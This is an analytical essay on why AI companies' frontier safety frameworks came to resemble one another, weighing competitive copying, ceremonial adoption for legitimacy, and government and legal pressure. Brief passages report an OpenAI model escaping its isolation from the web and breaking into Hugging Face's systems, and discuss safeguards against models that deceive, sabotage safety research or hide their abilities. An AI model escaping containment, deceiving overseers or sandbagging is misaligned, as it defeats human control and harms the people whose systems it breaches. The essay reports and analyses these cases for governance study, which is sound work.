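One new element, a model's ability to do AI research, developed across the three texts. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that its undefined fourth level might cover models that greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI made research ability part of its "model autonomy" category. Google made it a separate category with two thresholds, and its example for the lower one is a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenAI also added a persuasion category, a search for risks not yet listed, and yearly safety drills.

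It is harder to show that standards rose. OpenAI tested more often than Anthropic and gave its board an explicit power to overrule decisions. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise favourable review from December 2023, called for lower thresholds, and *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* criticised Google's framework. Google could respond to a warning by refining its tests instead of pausing, and it had not yet decided which safeguards went with which threshold. Both companies also left out one of Anthropic's better rules, which was to judge its models against a world without other advanced AI systems. Under that rule, a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. The companies built on a shared design, but some parts became stricter and others looser.

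### Why a company would copy a costly promise

Since a pause can lose customers to rivals, the race to the top needs some reward for joining in.

Reputation is the most obvious way companies could push one another to raise their standards. Once a competitor has published a policy, a company without one has to explain why. The British government made the comparison easy in October 2023, when six companies published outlines of their safety policies for the summit, as the government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes. But reputation also makes a strict promise riskier. Williams and Freund argue that a public commitment to pause raises the stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because breaking the commitment would attract scrutiny and possibly regulators. A company that wants credit for having a policy but not that risk can publish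 a similar one with a weaker commitment to pause.

The evidence on recruitment is fairly direct. In October 2023 OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the team that would write its policy, invited applications to join it, and offered $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten good ideas about catastrophic misuse. OpenAI said it would look for recruits among the best entrants. Researchers who worry about these risks can choose between several employers, so a company with no plan for the risks would probably find them harder to hire.

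There is less evidence about customers. In 2023, Anthropic compared its policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft, which ultimately benefits the buyer, and assured existing customers that nothing about their use of Claude would change. The comparison gave customers a reason to care about the policy, but Anthropic offered no evidence that they bought more because of it.

Companies that expect regulation have a reason to adopt frameworks early, because a government that wants rules quickly is likely to start from what companies already do. In its *Policy recap Q4 2023*, Anthropic hoped that its policy could serve as a guide for other developers and a prototype for regulation. A rival that expects such rules can write its own framework to get used to them early and gain a say in their content. This incentive depends on governments, so it overlaps with the explanation that governments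 pushed companies into adopting frameworks.

The first company to adopt a safeguard also shows the others what it costs. Until then, a rival can say that the safeguard is unworkable or would ruin the product. Anthropic reports that it put its third-level safeguards in place alone and at "reasonable costs" to the company. Unlike the reputational reward, this kind of learning would work even if nobody outside the industry were watching. But Anthropic warns that the next levels may be impossible for one company to reach, and cites the research organisation RAND, which says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A race to the top should therefore spread safeguards that a company can adopt at a reasonable cost, but stall when they become much more demanding.

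### The case of bioweapon classifiers

A company can copy a document quickly, so the best test of this view is a practice that takes money and engineering. One example is Anthropic's use of classifiers to block content about biological weapons. These are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. They use computing power on every conversation and sometimes block legitimate biologists.

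Anthropic's 2023 policy called for "classifiers or similar technologies" against catastrophic misuse once a model reached the policy's third level. In May 2025, the company activated that level's safeguards for the relevant models. These included input and output classifiers it had developed to meet the policy. Anthropic says some other companies have since implemented bioweapon-related classifiers "in a similar vein", but it does not name them.

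OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements, OpenAI says that its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction focus mainly on biological and chemical threats, and it lists classifiers among its monitoring tools. It also says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Anthropic describes the same precaution in its handling of biological risk. Two companies facing an ambiguous test result could independently decide to assume the worst, but this is at least a similarity in conduct as well as in wording.

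The order of events is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence. OpenAI put an automated monitor for biological and chemical threats on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated its third safety level. OpenAI may still have learned from Anthropic's published research on classifiers, but it acted before it could see how the full safeguards worked in Anthropic's products. Several companies' models were becoming good at biology at about the same time, and filtering is an obvious response for any company that runs its models on its own servers.

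Google's framework could help such a practice spread. Its first deployment level above the status quo calls for "the full suite of prevailing industry safeguards" against the relevant capability, where appropriate, including misuse filtering. If most leading companies adopt classifiers, Google's policy would favour adopting them too. In 2026, Anthropic similarly promised to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Under rules like these, one company's improvement can become the minimum for the others, but careless rivals can also weaken the requirement, as with DeepSeek's moving baselines.

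### Whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already drafting

Anthropic is judging its own influence and has an interest in finding that it raised other companies' standards. It competes partly on its reputation for safety, and its case for building dangerous technology is stronger if its example improves what others do. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have published frameworks anyway, Anthropic is taking credit for something it did not cause.

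Some evidence supports that objection. On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI (2023) said it was already developing a Preparedness Framework, and the risks it planned to track were essentially the four that appeared in December. It also described an older joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. The board had reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so OpenAI had a rule that tied release to capability at least six months before Anthropic's policy. OpenAI said it would use the lessons from the board in its new framework. However, the rule covered only deployment, and the critic of Google's framework quoted above complains that Microsoft had not published the thresholds.

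Google DeepMind had also begun its own work. It told the British government in a letter published on 27 October 2023 that a team from across the company was exploring a range of risk categories for future models, with recommended safeguards for each (Google DeepMind, 2023). The company would assign a model to a category before training, monitor it during training, and let an expert committee relax the safeguards afterwards. It was also building tests for biosecurity, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomous replication. The company is unlikely to have designed all of this in five weeks in response to a competitor.

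But neither statement proves that a draft existed before 19 September, when Anthropic's policy took effect. OpenAI's plans seem to have been unsettled even in late October, since its other announcement that month called the coming document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". More importantly, the small details that OpenAI shares with Anthropic appear only in December. These are the split between possession and use, the trigger based on effective compute and the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars. The October statement may have left them out because it was a short summary, but the simplest reading is that OpenAI decided to write a policy for its own reasons and then drew on what others had published for the contents.

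OpenAI may have been influenced by METR rather than Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the general idea and advised Anthropic on its text, and when OpenAI acknowledged "Responsible Scaling Policies" in December, it linked to METR's page. OpenAI avoided the name because, it said, capabilities can jump without an increase in scale. Anthropic had already defined "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements, so the difference was more in label than in substance. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a label that people associated with a competitor.

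Google was more open about its influences. Its framework cites Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's policy, METR and the British government as part of the conversation that informed it. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that the framework builds on the company's own research into dangerous capabilities and follows the "emerging approach" of responsible capability scaling. In a later summary of their work, Google DeepMind's safety researchers called the framework broadly similar to both rivals' policies (Google DeepMind, 2024). This is good evidence of influence, but Anthropic was only one of the four sources Google acknowledged.

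Earlier drafting does not rule out influence between companies. Anthropic's policy probably shaped what OpenAI and Google wrote, and may have sped up OpenAI's work, but both companies would probably have written frameworks even if Anthropic had published nothing. Influence can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped its commitment to pause, as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports that Anthropic offered in exchange.

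## The view that companies copied the form to gain legitimacy

Sceptics argue that many companies published safety frameworks mainly because governments and journalists had come to expect one from any responsible AI developer. On this view, a company could copy a rival's policy without believing in it.

The classic version of this argument comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) from its day-to-day work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often build formal structure because society expects a proper organisation to have it, rather than to coordinate the work, as conventional theory held. They called shared beliefs about what a proper organisation should have "myths", meaning ideas that people take for granted, whether or not they are true. A university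 that hires a Nobel laureate may get little extra teaching for its money, but it gains grants, better students and prestige.

A general rule may suit a particular case badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore loosen the connection between structure and work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They state their goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals and avoid measuring results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors, boards and government agencies usually go along with this because they find it easier to accept a credential than to check the work behind it.

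### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not follow its own policy. For example, a company's framework might require a new test for biological risks whenever a model's effective compute quadruples, but the company might release the larger model without running the test. Anyone with access to the company's records could detect that gap.

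In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. Suppose the company always runs the biology test on schedule, but the test is a multiple-choice exam. Neither a high score nor a low one would establish whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. An auditor who checked only for compliance would still find no problem.

Bromley and Powell considered means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential of the two, because demands for accountability now push organisations to do what they have written down. They expected it to make internal structures more complex, keep organisations constantly reforming and draw resources away from core goals. Safety frameworks show some outward signs of this, such as committees, responsible officers and frequent new versions. But companies in a young field that was learning quickly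 would also keep revising their rules.

Neither gap has to be deliberate. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 charities around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. They attribute the failure to carry out plans in daily work to a lack of capacity as well as will. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps emerged from uncoordinated local decisions.

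### Why the late adopters fit the theory

The theory applies best to the companies that published around the Paris summit of February 2025. Most of them were working to a deadline, and no inspector was checking their frameworks. They also faced technical uncertainty, which DiMaggio and Powell expected to make organisations more alike. A company in that position gets most of the credit by publishing something recognisable as a framework, whatever it contains.

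Research on hospitals suggests that late adopters behave differently from early ones. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examined the adoption of total quality management, then a fashionable method of improving an organisation's processes, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters customised the method to become more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy from it.

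AI companies fit this pattern only partly. The three earliest adopters did customise their frameworks. OpenAI, for example, scored each risk separately. But some later adopters also departed from the standard form. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA left out capability thresholds, the most recognisable part of a framework, which is odd if they were trying to look like the leaders. Meta was the only one of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) with thresholds based on outcomes, and xAI had quantitative thresholds.

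According to the same index, Meta had not made clear who would take the decisions, and xAI had not specified how crossing a threshold would lead to safeguards. Both companies had done original work on the thresholds, which outsiders tend to read first, but had linked them only weakly to action. Meyer and Rowan would expect roughly this, although a company that was still working out its procedures might leave the same gap.

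Critics make a similar charge in plainer language in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), saying that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The second criticism rests largely on a contrast between executives' reassuring statements and their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. That contrast doesn't show whether anyone carried out the steps in a framework. The finding on xAI is more relevant. More than a year after its first draft, the company still had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

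Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the institute's seven reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. Their grades are informed judgements, and a panel less worried about advanced AI would probably have given higher ones.

### The White House commitments

The most systematic evidence on conduct comes from a study of earlier promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani looked for public evidence of what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

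They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 judgements across the sixteen companies. Two of the four researchers scored every indicator independently, using only information that the companies had released. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the judgements, and all four researchers settled the rest. They blamed many of the disagreements on ambiguous wording in the commitments, so even careful readers could not always tell what a company had promised.

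The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores on individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information directly with other companies | 9 |
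| Publish its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Cover all the listed risks when testing models with simulated attacks | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |

All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan describe, since companies can easily display their membership but outsiders cannot see what members exchange. The perfect score for reporting capabilities is weak evidence that the promises changed anything, because companies already have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do.

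A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its promise, because a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where some silence may be sensible. The study gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and the whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that scores zero in the text and 100% in the table. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

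The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, which resembles the hospital pattern. But six of the seven July signatories made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, and they account for the entire lead. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37%, below the September average. Some of the later signatories, such as Salesforce and Scale AI, were in a different line of business. A company's size and type of business may therefore explain its score at least as well as when it signed.

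### Steps that companies took or missed

Frameworks can be tested more directly, because they list steps that a company has said it will take. The clearest failures involve deadlines. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised a revised version within three months, but it took six months to publish the full framework and released its Grok 4 model in the meantime. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its policy allowed. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first released the model in March 2025. Critics accused Google of breaking its promises to governments, though its own framework had set no deadline for the report.

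The theory of ceremonial adoption is hard to refute, as Anthropic's admission of a three-day delay shows. Reporting its own lapse seems to conflict with Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations avoid inspection, but it fits their prediction of elaborate displays of good faith, since admitting to so short a delay does the company little harm. Steps that cost a company money are better evidence against the theory. Anthropic promised bioweapon classifiers and then switched them on, and these are hard to dismiss as display because they add to the cost of every conversation.

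In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. It activated the associated safeguards, as it had promised, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards included automated monitoring and a trusted-access scheme for advanced capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Critics said OpenAI failed to take another promised step in the same launch.

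Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. The group read OpenAI's framework to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid its true abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. The company replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

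When a company narrows its reading of a rule just as the broader reading becomes inconvenient, it may be avoiding the rule, as a sceptic would expect, or its drafters may have failed to foresee the situation and had to clarify the text. Crilly and colleagues would call the gap intentional in the first case and emergent in the second. The public record does not show which it was.

A more serious allegation followed in July 2026, about a model that OpenAI had deployed only internally. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the model had met the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The founder of the Midas Project interpreted the framework the same way, partly because the model had operated independently for an extended period. If they are right, OpenAI missed the most important kind of step in its framework, which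 it was meant to take before any further development. But both critics were outsiders applying a definition stated in words, and they had no authority to decide whether the model met it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks, and there is little public information for checking this.

### Why a hollow text may not mean hollow conduct

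Vague wording can reflect immature science as easily as bad faith. A company cannot honestly publish a precise threshold for dangerous biological help if nobody can measure that help precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes differences between frameworks to the early stage of the field, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural at this point. But they also calculate that a company could score three times the median by adopting the best practices its peers already use. So although immature science explains why no company has a complete framework, it does not explain why companies leave out measures that a competitor has shown to be workable.

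A company may also do more than it publishes. Security teams have good reason to keep their methods private, and lawyers may prefer a modest promise that the company can easily exceed. The company's practice would then be safer than its policy, but the published text would be a poor guide to what it does. A company that was doing less than it promised could also keep its practices private.

Meyer and Rowan themselves denied that ceremony is fraud. They argued that people who publicly support a structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". A company that publishes a framework for appearances still has to hire people to run it, and some of those people will want it to work.

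Some evidence of this comes from the neighbouring field of AI ethics. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work at technology companies. The interviewees pushed for real changes and often managed to build their checks into the product release process. But they had little authority over the products, and they made the most progress when they could present an ethical concern as a regulatory or product-quality issue. Safety staff may be in a stronger position where a framework makes a release depend on their test results. Even so, the institute urges OpenAI in its 2026 index to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group.

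Publishing a framework also lets outsiders check whether the company follows it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of missing a step only because OpenAI had written the step down. The accusation also had some legal force, because California's law forbids large developers to make misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A company that wrote a framework for show in 2025 may therefore have given its critics a legal argument in 2026. But legal pressure can also lead companies to adopt frameworks for show. Bromley and colleagues cite research on the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which found that decoupling of policy from practice was more likely where coercion had driven adoption.

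## The view that governments and law produced the similarity

Governments were asking AI companies for safety policies before most companies had one, and since 2025 the EU and several American states have backed the idea with legal duties. Perhaps the frameworks look alike because the companies were all answering the same officials. Britain, South Korea and California wanted frameworks, which meets part of Simmons and colleagues' test for coercion. Their influence is harder to trace, because no government could threaten a penalty until 2025 and much of what officials asked for came from the companies themselves.

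### From a letter to a pledge

Before the Bletchley summit of 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had done so by 27 October. The government also published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to nine practices. The first was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards for each one, and prepares to pause if it cannot put those safeguards in place.

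The phrase was only slightly new, since Anthropic and METR were already writing about "responsible scaling". British officials turned the idea into advice for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind used the British phrase when it announced its own framework the following May. Google was therefore partly following a government that had itself followed METR and Anthropic.

The request led to few frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all answered it, but none published a framework until February 2025, about fifteen months later, when the Seoul deadline arrived. They could easily answer the request by describing what they already did, whereas a framework also commits a company to future action.

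Britain and South Korea got further in 2024 by turning the advice into a public promise with a date. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills, pledges and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the Seoul text was probably negotiated with the companies over several weeks. It ranks that text and a proposal by Anthropic as the two lightest of the nine. The hosts could offer a company a place beside its competitors in a prominent announcement, and if a company refused, its absence would have been noticed. This pressure was real, but it worked through reputation, which makes it hard to separate from copying for legitimacy. It also faded once the summit was over. The Midas Project later graded companies on how well they had kept their Seoul promises, and according to CSIS it gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

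### What the laws and the European code require

The table compares the EU's code of practice and the three state laws with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of the model's scale.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What it requires | Public? | Penalty | In effect |
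|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign; the AI Act duties behind it apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU designates | A framework with measurable risk tiers, safeguards, evaluation times, assigned responsibilities and a process for updates | The AI Office receives the framework; companies publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | None under the code; under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
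| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million | A framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, security for weights, outside evaluators and internal use of models | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same test as California | Largely the same as California | Yes, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
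| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, and the auditors who check them | A framework with risk assessment, safeguards and security; annual independent audits from 2028 | Yes, with redactions | Penalties for developers and auditors | Start of 2027 |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which includes xAI) | Internal controls, a safety team, an external auditor and a board committee; no framework | Only a roadmap for the controls | None | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

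The EU code is voluntary, but it supports duties that are required by law. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broad duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The code fills in the details, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

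The code is fairly strict about thresholds. Measure 4.1, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, requires signatories to define risk tiers that are "measurable", with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company therefore has to describe in advance what a more dangerous model would look like. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

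California's law gives companies more freedom over content. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it approaches each topic. It must explain how it defines and assesses thresholds, and it "may" use several tiers. The law therefore allows Anthropic's levels, OpenAI's High and Critical, and simpler schemes, and it doesn't specify where a threshold should be. The requirement to "comply with" the framework is probably the most important, because California's attorney general can take a company to court for breaking the promises in its framework, even though the company chose most of them itself.

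A $1 million fine is small even for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that California could cover. It amounts to 0.2% of that company's annual revenue, and far less for the leading developers. The EU's 3% fine is a more serious threat. In the United States, the bad publicity from a lawsuit probably matters more than the fine.

The regimes also differ in scope. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's test covers several times as many known models. CSIS concludes that California's test would reach only OpenAI and xAI. That is probably an undercount, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, and Anthropic has published a document to comply with the law. The American laws define a catastrophe as an incident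 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts violations of fundamental rights, environmental harm and disruption of critical infrastructure, and its code extends to large-scale manipulation.

The companies mostly sell in both Europe and the United States, and the two regimes require a similar kind of document, so a company can write one text that covers the wider set of risks. Beckert argues that different demands can make organisations less alike, but a shared text could limit how far European and American frameworks drift apart. Law may therefore make the structure of frameworks more uniform than their thresholds.

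### How companies shaped the laws

CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". The clearest failure was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have imposed duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The next year, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and focused on disclosure. A July 2025 version would have required companies to hire outside evaluators, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they use any.

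New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The state senate passed a stricter version in June 2025 than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Before becoming law, the bill lost its mandatory outside evaluations, its whistleblower protections, and a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk, and it adopted California's revenue test. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards California's text once the state had settled on one that companies could accept. This diffusion between governments resembles what Shipan and Volden found for cities and smoking laws.

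It is odd that New York dropped the deployment ban if the laws simply copied what companies were doing. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the twelve company frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, so New York required less than most companies had already promised on paper. CSIS thinks industry opposition is a likely reason lawmakers dropped such provisions. A company may sincerely promise to halt deployment and still oppose a law requiring it, because it can revise its own promise but not a statute.

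Much of the vocabulary also came from company texts. Google called its policy a Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul signatories promised a "safety framework", and California's statute now requires a "frontier AI framework". In 2025 Anthropic wrote a proposal for a transparency law for legislators who were debating the state bills. Anthropic recommended requiring only the largest developers to make disclosures, which is close to what California enacted. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that voluntary policies helped inform the new laws.

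Some terms also spread from the United States to the EU. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use the number, and CSIS says it also served as a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU's AI Act. CSIS describes the process as coevolution, in which many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, and it doubts that the EU simply exported its rules.

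Two things weaken the finding that laws mirror industry practice. First, CSIS used Anthropic's proposal as its only company text because Anthropic had written it to influence these debates, so some resemblance to the laws was likely. However, CSIS also cites an Oxford study that found substantial agreement between several companies' frameworks and the EU code. Second, Illinois went well beyond what companies were doing. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Standardised external audits were not industry practice.

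### The White House Accord

The Trump administration opposed regulation but still asked for safety commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. This led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed on 2 June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. The scheme's terms were still secret in September, when a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish them.

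The Accord of 29 September is public but has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its signatories agreed to develop internal controls, give a dedicated team responsibility for them, hire an external auditor and set up an independent board committee. The six companies already had several of these practices in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Microsoft and Amazon have safety frameworks but did not sign the Accord.

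On 3 December the six companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for these promises. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet all of its deadlines before any auditing had taken place.

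The Accord adds little to the if-then part of safety frameworks. It mentions tracking dangerous capabilities, but it does not require a company to set a threshold or say what it would do if a model reached one. Nvidia, whose framework lacks capability thresholds, could probably meet the Accord's terms without adding them. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, focuses on keeping models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That focus is probably a response more to an incident that summer than to any company's framework. An OpenAI model escaped the mechanism isolating it from the web and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

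The Accord's main contribution will probably be its auditors. Illinois does not require audits until 2028, and California and New York leave them optional. If the six companies hire credible auditors and give them enough access, the Accord will have brought forward a practice that lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring before dropping the idea. The administration was weighing whether to give the Accord's terms legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

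### Federal attempts to override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws, although its Republican leaders and the White House have tried several times to block them. In July 2025 Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were promoting new preemption language by November. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones.

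An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these measures depend on the courts or on the states backing down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested each federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

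Recent federal bills would replace the state laws with similar federal rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models". The FRONTIER Act, which two of the same lawmakers backed in July, includes risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Safety frameworks would therefore probably survive if either became law. A moratorium alone would remove the American legal duty without replacing it.

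Neither outcome looked close in the autumn. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. After the Accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles an earlier House task force had developed.

### One document for the law and another for ambitions

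Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework in addition to its older Preparedness Framework.

Once the law requires a company to follow its framework, every ambitious sentence in it becomes a possible violation. The company's lawyers will prefer a compliance document that promises only what the company is sure to deliver, and its safety staff can put the harder goals elsewhere. A regulator may then find that the company complies fully with a modest document, even though it misses the harder goals, which no regulator enforces.

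Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy looks like a further step in this direction. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself in public. The company says it borrowed this approach partly from the transparency legislation it had been promoting, so a style of law that relies on disclosure influenced the policy even where no law applied.

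Anthropic attributed the rewrite to ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that it could not achieve alone. It did not cite fear of liability. The rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that the law may have influenced it, but the reasons Anthropic gave could have produced the same division without any law. The voluntary part also goes further than the law in some respects. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, a public review by outside experts who can see a full or nearly full version of the report.

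Law still makes some promises firmer. A company covered by California's law can no longer quietly abandon its framework, because it must publish and justify any material change. The law also bans a developer's misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, even outside the compliance document, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Lying about a voluntary policy could therefore be illegal, but it would be much harder to punish a company for missing a goal it had openly labelled non-binding.

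So far, the law sets modest requirements that are harder for companies to escape than their more ambitious voluntary commitments, which they can change as they like. This arrangement is an improvement if companies were going to loosen their commitments anyway, because the law preserves part of them. It is not if they would otherwise have kept strict commitments, because they can now easily retreat to the legal minimum.

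### What state pressure cannot explain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before the Seoul pledge, when no law required one. Anthropic is the clearest case, because it published before the British government had collected any company's policy. It had signed the White House's voluntary commitments two months earlier, but those did not call for capability thresholds or a framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after Britain asked companies for their policies, so government interest may have encouraged them.

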